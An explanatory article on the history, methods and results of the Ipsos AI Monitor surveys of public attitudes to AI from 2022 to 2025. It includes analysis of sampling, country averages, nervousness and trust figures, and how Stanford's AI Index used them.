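# The Ipsos AI Monitor: history and editions, 2023 to 2025

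## Where the poll came from and how it works

The Ipsos AI Monitor is a poll of public attitudes to artificial intelligence (AI) that the market research company Ipsos runs about once a year in some 30 countries. Ipsos asks people whether they understand AI, whether it makes them nervous or excited, whether they trust the companies that use it, and how they expect it to affect their work and daily lives. Researchers elsewhere rely on the results; for example, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly collection of data on AI, draws on the Monitor for its chapter on public opinion.

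Ipsos began in France in 1975, and its shares trade on the Paris stock exchange. It works in 90 markets and has more than 5,000 clients. The Monitor serves that business as well as public debate. Matt Carmichael, the Ipsos vice president who introduces the reports, presented the 2025 results largely as advice to brands.

### The first edition

By Ipsos' count, the series began with a survey it ran for the World Economic Forum, the Geneva organisation known for its Davos meetings, and released on 5 January 2022. The series is commonly dated instead from 10 July 2023, when the company published *AI is making the world more nervous* (Ipsos, 2023), the press release for a survey titled "Global Views on A.I. 2023". But in the 2024 report, the first with the Monitor's name on its cover, Ipsos (2024) called the 2023 survey "the second instalment". *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present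 Mixed Signals for Brands* (Carmichael, 2025) describes the 2025 survey as the fourth, and *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (Ipsos, 2026) describes the 2026 survey as the fifth.

The series is not strictly annual. Ipsos did the interviews for the 2022 edition in late 2021 and the next round 18 months later. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in between, as Ipsos (2025) pointed out, so the 2022 edition is the only one with answers from before the launch. Any claim the Monitor supports about how ChatGPT changed opinion depends on that one survey for its baseline.

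Ipsos had polled on AI for the Forum before. Eurasia Review's *Public Concern Around Use Of Artificial Intelligence Is Widespread, Poll Finds* reports that in July 2019, 41% of more than 20,000 people in 27 countries said they were worried about the use of AI, 27% disagreed and 32% were undecided. That 41% is not directly comparable with the Monitor's figures for nervousness, because the earlier question was about the use of AI in general and the Monitor's is about how products and services using AI make the respondent feel. The undecided share was also far larger in 2019 than in the Monitor's 2024 edition, in which only 9% neither agreed nor disagreed that AI made them nervous.

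For the 2022 edition, Ipsos interviewed 19,504 adults in 28 countries between 19 November and 3 December 2021. It defined AI for them as computers and robots doing things that traditionally require human intelligence, then asked whether they agreed with eight statements. On average across the countries, 64% said they had a good understanding of what AI is, but only 50% said they knew which products and services use it. Six in ten expected such products to change their daily lives profoundly within three to five years, and 49% thought this had already happened. Six in ten also said the products made life easier, while 52% saw more benefits than drawbacks. Half trusted companies that use AI as much as they trusted other companies, and 39% said that AI products made them nervous. Ipsos' *Global Opinions and Expectations about Artificial Intelligence* (2022) has the full tables.

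Before ChatGPT, Ipsos measured only nervousness about AI, not excitement. It later adopted the phrase "wonder and worry" to describe the two existing side by side.

Respondents also said whether AI would make 13 areas of life better or worse for them and their families. Education and entertainment ranked highest, with 77% expecting improvement in each, compared with 47% for employment, 42% for the cost of living, and 37% for freedom and legal rights. These figures can't be compared with later editions either, because by 2024 Ipsos was asking about a shorter list and offering a third answer, "stay the same". A fall from the 47% who expected AI to improve employment to the 37% who in 2024 thought it would improve their job would mostly reflect the change of question.

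Ipsos interpreted the 2022 results in terms of national wealth. In *Opinions about AI vary depending on countries' level of economic development* (2022), it reported that people in emerging countries claimed more knowledge of AI, trusted the companies behind it more and expected more good from it than people in high-income countries. The title of the World Economic Forum's *Emerging Economies More Optimistic about Artificial Intelligence, Survey Finds* (2022) makes the same contrast. At the extremes, 78% of respondents in China and 76% in Saudi Arabia saw more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 35% in the United States, 32% in Canada and 31% in France.

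The country tables support this reading on benefits and trust, with exceptions. South Korea, a rich country, scored 62% on benefits, higher than Turkey (60%) and South Africa (57%). The reading does not hold for nervousness. The most nervous countries were India (53%), South Africa and the United States (both 52%), and Australia and Saudi Arabia (both 51%), which have little in common economically. Japan (20%), Italy (26%) and Russia (28%) were the least nervous.

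Ipsos also described trust in companies that use AI as "highly correlated" with familiarity. Its chart shows a fairly loose link, with an R² of 0.343 across the 28 countries, meaning that differences in claimed understanding account for about a third of the variation in trust. South Africans were the most likely to claim a good understanding of AI, at 78%, but their trust was only six points above the average.

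### How Ipsos collects the answers

Every edition runs on Global Advisor, Ipsos's online platform for polling many countries at once. Online respondents have signed up to take surveys, so they are not a random sample of the whole population. Ipsos aims for about 1,000 people in some countries and about 500 in the rest. In 2022, 11 countries had the larger sample and 17 had the smaller, for a total of about 19,500. Ipsos's press release gave the total as 19,504 near the top and 19,054 in the notes. Given the sample sizes, the second figure is almost certainly a typo with two digits swapped. The Forum copied both figures.

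In most countries, respondents are aged 16 to 74. The minimum age is 18 in a handful of countries, including the United States, Canada and South Africa. In the Southeast Asian countries that joined in 2023, it is 20 (Thailand) or 21 (Indonesia and Singapore).

Ipsos then weights each sample to match the country's latest census. If people over 55 make up a third of a country's adults but only a sixth of its sample, each of their answers counts double. Weighting corrects the mix of ages and other traits in the sample, but it can't add people who are never online. If 60-year-olds who take internet surveys feel differently about technology from those who don't, weighting won't correct for that either, which is a real concern in a poll about AI.

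Ipsos is open about part of this problem. It treated 16 of the 28 samples in 2022 as representative of adults under 75. The other 12 were Brazil, Chile, China, Colombia, India, Malaysia, Mexico, Peru, Russia, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey, where the respondents were more urban, educated or affluent than the population. Ipsos advises readers to take such results as the views of the more "connected" part of the country, and "connected sample" is a convenient name for them. (Ireland, which joined in 2023, has an uncertain status: Ipsos put it in neither group that year and among the connected samples in 2024.)

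The 12 connected samples cover most of the emerging countries in the survey, so when Ipsos compares emerging countries with rich ones, it is also comparing connected samples with general ones. An average of 65% in the connected samples saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI, against 42.5% in the other 16 countries, a gap of more than 22 points. Differences by education give a rough limit on how much of that gap the sampling could explain. Averaged across all the countries, 59% of highly educated people saw more benefits, against 45% of those with the least education, so even a sample made up entirely of the first group would be only 14 points above one made up entirely of the second. The divide between emerging and rich countries is therefore real but smaller than it looks, unless opinion in emerging countries splits much more sharply by education than it does on average, or people who are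 offline think very differently.

Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) used a more expensive method than the Ipsos poll. It used nationally representative samples, with phone interviews in 13 countries and face-to-face interviews in ten. Those ten included Brazil, Indonesia, Mexico, South Africa and Turkey, where Ipsos samples the more connected part of the population.

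India is the one country where Ipsos has moved some way in that direction. In 2022 the Indian sample was about 500 people, all interviewed online. For the 2023 and 2024 editions Ipsos interviewed about 2,200 people, roughly 1,800 face-to-face and 400 online. The sample still came only from towns and cities and from the upper and middle social classes, so it does not represent India as a whole. The switch also means that Indian results from before and after it are not directly comparable. The share of Indian respondents who said they had a good understanding of AI fell from 72% in 2022 to 64% in 2023, but it is impossible to tell how much of that drop came from the change in method.

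A known weakness of the agree/disagree format is that some people tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster gives them. If that habit is stronger in some countries than in others, it will look like a difference of opinion. The 2022 tables are consistent with this, though they don't prove it. Saudi respondents were among the most nervous and also among the most convinced of AI's benefits, while Japan had the lowest agreement, or tied for it, on four of the eight statements, including the one on nervousness. A high or low national figure on a single statement is therefore weaker evidence than a change in that figure over time. Nervousness and excitement have been two separate statements since 2023, and a person can agree with both, so the two percentages don't represent separate groups of people.

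Ipsos reports the poll's precision as a "credibility interval" of plus or minus 3.5 points for a sample of 1,000 and 5 points for a sample of 500. It uses a Bayesian calculation because the usual margin of error assumes random selection, which an online panel lacks. The intervals are slightly wider than the usual margins for random samples of those sizes, which are 3.1 and 4.4 points. They account for chance variation in who responds, but not for differences between the panel and the country's population.

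Comparing two editions takes more caution, because both figures are uncertain. Two independent 5-point intervals combine to √(5² + 5²), or about 7 points. A country with a sample of 500 must therefore change by about 7 points before the difference exceeds the combined uncertainty, and a country with a sample of 1,000 by about 5. The average across countries is much less uncertain, since chance errors in one country tend to cancel those in another. The uncertainty in the 2022 average, calculated the same way, is a little under one point.

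### The editions side by side

| Edition | Title | Released | Interviews | Countries | Sample | Countries added or dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Global Opinions and Expectations about Artificial Intelligence | 5 January 2022 | 19 November – 3 December 2021 | 28 | 19,504 | First edition |
| 2023 | Global Views on A.I. 2023 | 10 July 2023 | 26 May – 9 June 2023 | 31 | 22,816 | Added: Indonesia, Ireland, New Zealand, Romania, Singapore, Thailand. Dropped: China, Russia, Saudi Arabia |
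| 2024 | The Ipsos AI Monitor 2024 | June 2024 | 19 April – 3 May 2024 | 32 | 23,685 | Added: China, Switzerland. Dropped: Romania |
| 2025 | The Ipsos AI Monitor 2025 | June 2025 | 21 March – 4 April 2025 | 30 | 23,216 | Dropped: China, New Zealand |
| 2026 | Ipsos AI Monitor 2026 | June 2026 | – | 32 | – | China back in |

The 2024 and 2025 reports have only a month on their covers. Other dates often come from Ipsos's national offices, which publish on their own schedules. Ipsos's *Australians most nervous globally about AI* (2023) came out a day after the global release. Ipsos posted the 2025 edition on its Danish site on 13 June, and PR Times' *45% of Japanese Respondents Say AI Has Significantly Changed Their Daily Lives* (2026), which covers the Japanese release of the 2026 edition, is dated 4 June. Country counts can also differ. Ipsos's *Understanding Aotearoa New Zealand* (2025),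 a July version of the 2025 edition, covers 31 countries, apparently because it adds New Zealand to the 30 in the global report.

### The country average and the repeat countries

Ipsos's "global" figures are unweighted averages of the national percentages, so Ireland counts as much as India. Ipsos says that it does not adjust for population and that the average is not meant as a world total. Less obviously, the average can also change even if nobody changes their opinion.

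Suppose a poll covers five countries, in which 30%, 35%, 40%, 45% and 50% of people are excited about AI. The average is 40%. A year later those figures are unchanged, but the poll has added a sixth country, where 82% of people are excited. The average is now 47%, and a newspaper could report a seven-point rise in enthusiasm. If the sixth country leaves the poll the year after, the average returns to 40%, and the newspaper could report a fall.

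The jump equals the difference between the new country's figure and the old average, divided by the new number of countries, here 42 ÷ 6. With 30 countries already in the poll, the same country would add only about 1.4 points. But headline changes in the Monitor are often that small, and countries join and leave in groups. Ipsos dropped China, Russia and Saudi Arabia from its 2023 line-up. Removing them from the 2022 results lowers the average for "more benefits than drawbacks" from 52% to 50%, with no change in anyone's answers. China is a particular problem because it was in the 2022, 2024 and 2026 editions but not those of 2023 and 2025, so every comparison of headline averages between consecutive editions includes China in only one of the two.

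A fair comparison between two editions uses only the countries that appear in both. The headline average for nervousness rose 13 points between 2022 and 2023, from 39% to 52%, but Ipsos put the rise at 12 points across the 24 countries it counted as appearing in both editions. The two country lists actually have 25 names in common. Ipsos most likely left out India, where the method had changed. Without India, the national figures give an average rise of 11.6 points, which rounds to Ipsos's 12; with India, the average is 11.4.

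## The 2023 edition: "Global Views on A.I."

Ipsos began interviewing for *Global Views on A.I. 2023* (2023) on 26 May 2023, six months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Ipsos' headline, that AI was making the world more nervous, was based on a rise in average nervousness from 39% to 52%.

### New questions and main results

Ipsos dropped one of its eight agree/disagree statements, the one about AI products making life easier, and added three: that AI products make the respondent excited, that AI can be trusted not to discriminate against any group of people, and that companies using AI will protect personal data. Ipsos also asked workers how likely AI was to change how they do their current job within five years, and how likely it was to replace that job. The shorter, six-item list of life areas also dates from this edition.

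The table gives the results for all ten statements. The last column covers only the 24 countries that Ipsos counted as appearing in both editions.

| Statement (shortened) | Average agreeing | Highest | Lowest | Change since 2021, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I have a good understanding of what AI is | 67% | Indonesia 84% | Japan 43% | +3 |
| AI products will profoundly change my daily life in the next 3–5 years | 66% | South Korea 82% | France 51% | +7 |
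| I trust AI not to discriminate | 56% | Thailand 83% | Sweden 33% | New |
| AI products have more benefits than drawbacks | 54% | Indonesia 78% | France, United States 37% | +3 |
| AI products make me excited | 54% | Thailand 80% | Sweden 32% | New |
| AI products make me nervous | 52% | Australia 69% | Japan 23% | +12 |
| I trust companies that use AI as much as other companies | 52% | Thailand 73% | United States 36% | +3 |
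| I know which products and services use AI | 51% | Indonesia 76% | Belgium, New Zealand, United States 35% | +1 |
| I trust companies that use AI to protect my personal data | 50% | Thailand 72% | France, Japan, United States 32% | New |
| AI products have profoundly changed my daily life in the past 3–5 years | 49% | South Korea 73% | Belgium, Ireland, Sweden 31% | +1 |

Ipsos emphasized the gap between the 67% who said they understood AI and the 51% who said they knew which products use it. The gap was widest in Hungary, at 73% against 37%, and nearly as wide in the United States. Since the 51% figure had barely changed in 18 months, Ipsos concluded that awareness was not keeping up with the spread of AI. That may be right, but both figures are self-reported. If many more products used AI in 2023 than in 2021, a steady share could also mean that people were roughly keeping up.

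Excitement and nervousness were almost equally common on average, but few countries were close to the average. In Thailand, 80% were excited and 57% nervous, compared with 36% and 63% in the United States and 51% and 23% in Japan. Across the 31 countries, the correlation between the two was only about −0.2, so a country's excitement is a poor predictor of its nervousness.

Excitement was generally higher in emerging countries, with South Korea (76%) the main exception. Nervousness was more closely linked to language. The six most nervous countries were all mainly English-speaking (Australia, Great Britain, Canada, New Zealand, the United States and Ireland). Ipsos said nervousness was lowest in Japan, South Korea and Eastern Europe, which is mostly right, although Romania (50%) was close to the average.

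On 11 July, two Ipsos offices gave conflicting accounts of who was most nervous about AI. Ipsos in Australia correctly reported that Australians were the most nervous people in the survey. Ipsos' *AI is making the world and most Asian markets nervous* (2023) opened with the claim that Asians were. India (58%), Thailand (57%) and Malaysia (55%) ranked next after the six English-speaking countries, but Japan was the least nervous country and South Korea the third least. A similar claim about job replacement would have been better supported, since workers in Thailand, Malaysia and Indonesia were the most likely to expect it.

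David Elliott, a director at Ipsos in Australia, attributed Australians' nervousness partly to not understanding AI and called for mass education, but the survey results don't suggest that education would help much. Australians did claim less understanding than average, at 59%. But the Japanese claimed the least understanding of anyone and were the least nervous, while Americans claimed average understanding and were among the most nervous. Highly educated people were also slightly more nervous than the least educated (54% to 51%).

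Excitement fell with age, from 64% in Generation Z, the youngest adults, to 60% among millennials, 51% in Generation X and 38% among baby boomers, the oldest group. Nervousness was 51% or 52% in all four. Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* seems to conflict with this, as it found that 61% of Americans aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited about AI in the summer of 2023, against 42% of those under 30. The wording of Pew's question helps explain the difference, because it had people weigh the two feelings against each other. If older people are just as nervous as the young but much less excited, as in the Ipsos data, more of them will say they are more concerned than excited.

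### What workers expected

Ipsos asked only the 14,782 employed respondents about their current jobs. On average, 57% thought AI was likely to change how they do their job within five years, ranging from 87% in Indonesia to 35% in Germany and Sweden. An average of 36% thought AI was likely to replace their job, ranging from 69% in Thailand to 17% in Sweden. Ipsos used the 36% figure in the second line of its press release, which said that one in three workers expected AI to lead to the loss of their current job.

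Although 36% of workers thought AI was likely to replace their job, only 16% expected it to make their job worse over the next three to five years, while 37% expected it to make their job better and 39% expected no change. So at least 20% of workers thought replacement likely without expecting AI to make their job worse. In Thailand, 69% expected replacement and 66% expected improvement, so at least 35% of Thai workers gave both answers. The groups most likely to expect replacement were also the most likely to expect improvement. Among workers who described themselves as decision makers, 47% thought AI would probably replace their job and 48% thought it would improve it, compared with 31% on both questions for other workers. Some workers who expected both may have pictured AI taking over their present tasks while they moved on to better ones, and others may not have thought the two answers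 through.

People were gloomier about the job market as a whole, the only one of the six areas in which more expected AI to make things worse (36%) than better (32%). More people expected AI to improve the time it takes them to get things done (54%), their entertainment (51%), their health (39%) and their country's economy (34%). South Koreans were the least hopeful about the job market, with 17% expecting AI to improve it, although only Thais were more excited about AI.

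### How much nervousness rose

Ipsos gives both figures for the rise in the same report. The summary has 13 points, from the headline averages, and a later chart has 12, from the repeat countries. Calculated from the national percentages, the rises are 12.6 and 11.6 points, so the gap is also one point before rounding.

The six new countries contributed more to that extra point than the three that left the poll. The new countries averaged 55.5%, compared with 50.7% in the repeat countries, and Ireland and New Zealand raised the figure most. Dropping the other three hardly changed the average because nervousness had been low in China (30%) and Russia (28%) but high in Saudi Arabia (51%). India, at 58%, also raised the headline average slightly. The 12-point figure is the better one to use.

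Nervousness did not fall in any of the 24 countries, but the size of the rise varied enormously:

| Country | 2021 | 2023 | Change reported by Ipsos, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 26% | 50% | +24 |
| France | 32% | 52% | +19 |
| Australia | 51% | 69% | +18 |
| Chile | 36% | 54% | +18 |
| United States | 52% | 63% | +11 |
| Japan | 20% | 23% | +3 |
| Spain | 48% | 51% | +3 |
| South Africa | 52% | 53% | +1 |

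(Ipsos worked from unrounded figures, so its change for France is a point less than the difference between the two percentages.)

The rise was not confined to one region or one kind of respondent. In 18 of the 24 countries it was larger than the combined uncertainty of the two samples. It fell within that uncertainty in Colombia, Japan, South Africa, Spain and Turkey, and Malaysia was borderline. The rise was also fairly similar in the two kinds of sample: about 13 points in the 16 countries where Ipsos considers its sample representative, and between 9 and 10 in the eight with connected samples.

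Ipsos interpreted the increase as a sign that people were increasingly worried about AI harming them. But over the same 18 months, the share who saw more benefits than drawbacks rose by three points in the countries surveyed both times, as did the share who trusted companies that use AI as much as they trusted other companies. In the Netherlands, nervousness rose by 14 points and belief in AI's benefits rose by ten. People seem to have become more uneasy about AI without thinking worse of it overall.

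The University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* reports that people had become less trusting of AI and more worried about it since a 17-country survey conducted before ChatGPT's release. Its later interviews took place in the winter of 2024–25, so the decline could have come after the 2023 Ipsos survey. The Ipsos statement also compares AI companies only with other companies, so agreement with it could remain steady even if trust in both were falling.

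### Was it ChatGPT?

The July 2023 press release mentions only "a surge in new AI applications" and does not name ChatGPT. Ipsos made the connection explicit in 2026, when it wrote of a sudden shift in attitudes with "the earthquake that was the introduction of ChatGPT". The timing and breadth of the rise are consistent with this explanation, since people in many countries encountered the same product within a few months.

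Two surveys 18 months apart can't show when the change happened, though. ChatGPT was not yet public for the first 12 of those months, and nervousness could already have been rising. Pew Research Center (2026) lists the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life as 37% in November 2021, 38% in mid-December 2022 and 52% by early August 2023. Pew changed the wording after 2021, so the flat first year is less certain than the jump that followed. The last two surveys used the same wording, and the December 2022 survey began less than two weeks after ChatGPT's launch. Most of the rise therefore seems to have come after the launch, at least in the United States.

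Surveys in Switzerland, which was not yet in the Ipsos poll, also found a fall in acceptance of AI. For *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025) surveyed about 1,500 Swiss residents in early 2022 and a similar number in the summer of 2023. Both surveys asked how acceptable it would be for an AI system to make each of seven decisions, such as granting a loan, diagnosing a patient or releasing a prisoner. Averaged over the seven, "not acceptable at all" rose from 24% of answers to 30%, and the share wanting only humans to decide rose from 18% to 26%. None of these decisions is a typical use of a chatbot, so the fall in acceptance extended to AI in general.

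Baumann and colleagues wrote only that the boom in generative AI was "associated with" the change, and the same caution applies to the Ipsos results. To isolate the effect of ChatGPT, a researcher would need a group of people it had not reached. By the summer of 2023 few such people were left in Switzerland, where Baumann and colleagues found that 96% had heard of ChatGPT and 45% had tried it. The Ipsos results don't record who had used ChatGPT, so they can't show whether users and non-users differed. Image generators such as Stable Diffusion and DALL-E 2 had also come out around the same time as ChatGPT.

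ChatGPT may have influenced people's views of AI largely through the news. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, studied 5,846 articles published on 18 of the most visited English-language news sites in the six months before and after the launch. After the launch, coverage of AI rose tenfold, and articles linked AI more closely with danger and risk. The study makes no causal claim, and English-language coverage can't be the whole explanation, because nervousness rose most in Italy and France. Still, news coverage would help explain Pew Research Center's finding that, among Americans who had heard a lot about AI, the share who were more concerned than excited rose from 31% in December 2022 to 47% the following summer.

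ChatGPT and the publicity that followed it probably account for much of the rise, but it is unclear how much each contributed.

Ipsos did not ask about excitement in 2021, so it is also unclear how excitement had changed by 2023. People may have become more excited as well as more nervous, in which case the 2023 headline covered only half of the change. The nearest substitute is the statement about benefits and drawbacks. Its 2023 figure was within five points of the figure for excitement in 25 of the 31 countries, and it had risen by three points since 2021, so a small rise in excitement is a reasonable guess. In Pew's American surveys, the share who were more excited than concerned fell from 18% in 2021 to 10% in 2023. That may suggest a fall in excitement, but people could also have left that group by becoming more concerned while staying just as excited.

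## The 2024 edition: the first called the AI Monitor

Ipsos gave the poll its present name in June 2024, when it published *The Ipsos AI Monitor 2024*. The previous title was "Global Views on A.I." Ipsos kept nine of the ten agree/disagree statements. It replaced the one about trusting companies that use AI as much as other companies, the only measure of trust that dated from before ChatGPT, with one about trusting people not to discriminate. Ipsos also added disinformation to the list of things that AI might make better or worse.

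The report exists in two versions with the same tables. Matt Carmichael introduced the international version under the heading "A peak or plateau?" Hamish Munro, Ipsos's chief executive for Asia-Pacific, introduced the Asia-Pacific version, which omits that question and opens by reporting that an average of 62% in the region were excited about AI products. *APAC divided on the AI revolution* (Buaya, 2024), an article dated 7 June, gave 62% as the figure for Asia, but that average includes Australia and New Zealand, where excitement was low. The eight Asian countries averaged 68%.

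### The results

Most of the headline averages changed by no more than a point or two. The last column of the table shows the change across only the 30 countries surveyed in both years, calculated from rounded national percentages. It leaves out China and Switzerland, which were absent in 2023, and Romania, which was absent in 2024.

| Statement (shortened) | 2023 average | 2024 average | Change in the 30 repeat countries, in points |
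|---|---|---|---|
| I have a good understanding of what AI is | 67% | 67% | +0.7 |
| AI products will profoundly change my daily life in the next 3–5 years | 66% | 66% | +0.8 |
| AI products have more benefits than drawbacks | 54% | 55% | +0.5 |
| I trust AI not to discriminate | 56% | 54% | −1.6 |
| AI products make me excited | 54% | 53% | −1.6 |
| I know which products and services use AI | 51% | 52% | +0.6 |
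| AI products make me nervous | 52% | 50% | −0.9 |
| AI products have profoundly changed my daily life in the past 3–5 years | 49% | 50% | +0.9 |
| I trust companies that use AI to protect my personal data | 50% | 47% | −2.4 |

The combined uncertainty of a change averaged over 30 countries is a little more than one point. Three of the nine changes are larger than that, and all three are decreases.

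The clearest change was in trust over personal data, which fell in 22 of the 30 countries, including by 11 points in Brazil and Turkey and 10 in Poland. In Canada, it fell from 34% to 28%. The decline was concentrated among the young. Trust fell from 55% to 49% among Generation Z but rose from 42% to 43% among baby boomers.

China's return had a large effect on the averages. China ranked first or joint first on six of the ten statements, with 80% excited about AI products and 83% seeing more benefits than drawbacks. Only Japan was less nervous. Ireland (67%) overtook Australia (64%) as the most nervous country.

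On average, 60% of workers expected AI to change how they do their job within five years, up from 57% the year before, and 36% again thought it likely to replace their job. Only 11% called replacement "very likely". Generation Z was much more likely than the baby boomers to expect replacement, at 46% against 26%, and both figures were within a point of the previous year's. Retirement may explain some of that gap, since a 64-year-old who plans to retire at 67 has little reason to expect AI to replace their job before then.

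The national figures on job replacement almost certainly contain a mistake. They show 52% of American workers expecting AI to replace their jobs, up from 28% a year earlier, and 63% of Turkish workers, up from 42%. But for both countries, all five figures, from "very likely" to "not likely at all", are identical to those for a separate question about AI changing how people work. Ipsos seems to have copied two rows into the wrong table, so the 52% is not safe to cite. The error may also explain why Carmichael's introduction gives the average as 37% when the rest of the report has 36%. The national figures as printed average 37%, but the average falls to 36% if the two countries are returned to their 2023 levels.

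### Peak or plateau?

Carmichael offered two explanations for why attitudes changed so little that year. One was that many attitudes had peaked, as people got used to AI and their worry stopped growing. In that case, the 2-point fall in nervousness might reflect "a growing comfort with AI tools". The other was that attitudes had only reached a plateau, and worry or wonder would rise again as AI spread into entertainment, schools and workplaces.

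The two explanations differ mainly in what they predict, so a single edition can't decide between them. But the peak reading also leans on the 2-point fall, and that can be checked. Adding up the national percentages for the 30 repeat countries gives:

- 2023: 1,557 ÷ 30 = 51.9%
- 2024: 1,529 ÷ 30 = 51.0%

The fall is therefore about 0.9 points, less than half the 2-point drop in the rounded headline figures. Before rounding, the headline average fell 1.4 points, from 51.8% to 50.4%. About half a point of that came from the change in the country list, nearly all of it because China, where only 34% were nervous, was included again. Switzerland (51%) and Romania (50%) were too close to the average to make much difference.

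Ipsos called the fall "well within the margins". A 2-point change in one country is, but a real 2-point fall in the average would have been meaningful. The 0.9-point fall is within the uncertainty.

Nervousness fell in only 16 countries, rose in 11 and stayed the same in three. It fell by seven points in both Italy and India, which together account for half of the total fall. Italy had recorded the steepest rise in the 2023 edition, so part of its drop may be a return from an unusually high reading.

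Excitement about AI fell by 1.6 points in the countries surveyed in both editions, more than nervousness did. This seems at odds with the idea that people were growing more comfortable with AI. The overall average for excitement fell only from 54% to 53% because China, where 80% were excited, joined the survey.

The national figures are evidence against another implication of the peak reading, that nervousness should have fallen most where people were becoming most familiar with AI. Across the 30 countries, the change in nervousness had a correlation of about +0.5 with the change in claimed understanding, and a slightly higher one with the change in agreement that AI had already changed people's daily lives. Belgium, Ireland and New Zealand had the largest gains in claimed understanding, and all three became a little more nervous. Ipsos (2024) described New Zealand as more informed about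 AI but still nervous about it. Munro nevertheless told Buaya's publication, Mediaweek, that more education might help build confidence.

However, this correlation is weak evidence that familiarity makes people nervous. Agreement with all nine repeated statements, including those about nervousness and excitement, rose in Ireland and fell in Brazil and Malaysia. Opinions about AI rarely all move in the same direction. A change in who answered, or in how readily they agreed with any statement, would produce this pattern, and would also make understanding and nervousness rise or fall together.

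The 2024 results offer little evidence that people were growing more comfortable with AI. Nervousness had stopped rising, which is consistent with either a plateau or a peak, and only later editions could show whether it would rise again.

### Disinformation

Ipsos asked whether AI would make the amount of disinformation on the internet better or worse over the next three to five years. On average, 37% said worse, 30% said better and 23% expected no change. Carmichael thought the result especially important in 2024, when countries with about half the world's population were holding elections.

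He also described disinformation as the area in which people were least hopeful about AI. That is correct, but the answers about disinformation were only a point away from those about the job market, which 31% expected AI to improve and 36% expected it to harm.

Answers also differed sharply by country. More than half of respondents in Sweden (55%), New Zealand (53%) and Australia (52%) expected AI to make disinformation worse. In 13 countries, though, more people expected AI to make the problem better than worse, with China (50% to 23%), India (49% to 23%) and Thailand (47% to 18%) among the most hopeful. Argentina is the only one of the 13 where Ipsos considers its sample representative of the general adult population, so it is hard to say how widely people in the other 12 share this optimism.

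The wording may have added some noise as well. "Better" presumably means less disinformation, but respondents had to work that out for themselves.

### Trust in AI and trust in people

For the other new question, Ipsos asked whether people agreed with the statement "I trust people not to discriminate or show bias towards any group of people", and compared the answers with those for the same statement about AI. On average, 54% agreed with the statement about AI and 45% with the one about people. Ipsos repeated both statements in 2025 and got the same averages. Carmichael concluded that "we actually trust our fellow humans less than we trust the computers", and Ipsos claimed as one of its main findings that in 29 of the 32 countries more people think humans are more likely to discriminate than AI is.

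But Ipsos asked about the two in separate questions and subtracted one percentage from the other. It never asked which was more likely to discriminate.

In Germany, 48% trusted AI not to discriminate and 44% trusted people not to. The published figures do not show how much these two groups overlapped. If everyone who trusted people also trusted AI, only 4% of Germans trusted AI alone, and the other 96% trusted both or neither. If the groups did not overlap at all, 48% trusted only AI and 44% trusted only people. In either case, fewer than half of Germans thought that humans were likelier than AI to discriminate.

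The count of 29 also treats every gap as equal, however small. In nine of those countries the gap was 4 points or less:

| Gap in AI's favour | Countries |
|---|---|
| 17 to 26 points | Argentina, Brazil, Peru, Colombia, Chile, Poland, Mexico, South Korea, China |
| 5 to 14 points | Japan, Turkey, Sweden, Thailand, Spain, Malaysia, Netherlands, Hungary, United States, Canada, Belgium |
| 1 to 4 points | Germany, France, Indonesia, New Zealand, Great Britain, South Africa, Singapore, Australia, Italy |
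| None | India, Switzerland |
| 5 points in people's favour | Ireland |

Ipsos did not publish how many people answered the two questions differently, which is needed to judge whether a gap of a few points could be chance. The 1-point gaps in Singapore, Australia and Italy are best read as no difference.

The larger gaps are more convincing, especially in Latin America, where Argentina's reached 26 points. But a large gap does not necessarily mean high trust in AI. Swedes trusted AI least, at 33%, and still had a 13-point gap because only 20% trusted people. South Africans were among the most trusting of AI, at 72%, but 70% also trusted people. It is safer to say that agreement across the 32 countries was usually higher for the statement about AI, and by a wide margin in about nine of them.

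The chart of these gaps wrongly gives the average as 6 points. The correct figure is 9 (54 minus 45), and the 32 national gaps on the chart also average about 9. Six is the correct average for a similar chart earlier in the report, on trust over personal data (47% agreeing minus 41% disagreeing), so Ipsos probably copied the label from that chart by mistake.

### How Stanford's AI Index used the series

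Stanford's AI Index has used the Ipsos results in each of its last three reports, but it has not always handled the changing country list the same way.

Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* used the first two editions. Its opening highlight was that nervousness had risen by 13 points and that the share expecting AI to change their lives dramatically had risen from 60% to 66%. Both comparisons use the headline averages, so the rise in nervousness is a point higher than in the countries surveyed both times. The report's table of changes by country avoids this problem by including only the 24 countries that Ipsos had counted as appearing in both editions. The report also describes the changes as happening "over the last year", although the two surveys were 18 months apart.

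The following year's chapter used the Asia-Pacific version of the 2024 edition. Capstick (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025*, led with the rise in the share of respondents seeing more benefits than drawbacks, from 52% in 2022 to 55% in 2024, and described the world as growing "cautiously optimistic". These headline averages again come from different sets of countries, but this time that barely affected the increase. In the 26 countries that Ipsos surveyed in both years, the average rose 2.8 points, from 51.2% to 54.0%. Capstick also reported that the share had increased in 18 of those 26 countries, which is a sounder basis for the claim of growing optimism.

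Capstick was less careful about Ireland. She averaged each country's changes in awareness, trust and excitement, but not nervousness, and found that Ireland had one of the sharpest increases. She attributed this to "positive user experiences", citing a rise in the share of Irish people who said that AI products had profoundly changed their daily lives. But those changes may not have been positive, and nervousness rose by five points in Ireland, more than in any other country.

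In both reports, the main chart of global opinion included nervousness but not excitement, which appeared only in the country charts.

The 2026 report added data on excitement to that chart and acknowledged that the set of countries had changed over time. Stanford HAI obtained Chinese results for 2025 that Ipsos had left out of its published report. But it reported that 59% saw more benefits than drawbacks in 2025, up from 55%, while Ipsos had published 56% for 2025.

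Adding China can't account for the difference. The 30 published countries average 56.0%. Even if every Chinese respondent had agreed, the average would have been (30 × 56.0 + 100) ÷ 31, or 57.4%. Stanford HAI reported that agreement in China had risen by nine points since 2022, which implies about 87% and an average of 57%. Stanford HAI did not explain the other two points, which help to turn a small increase into the largest rise in the series on that statement.

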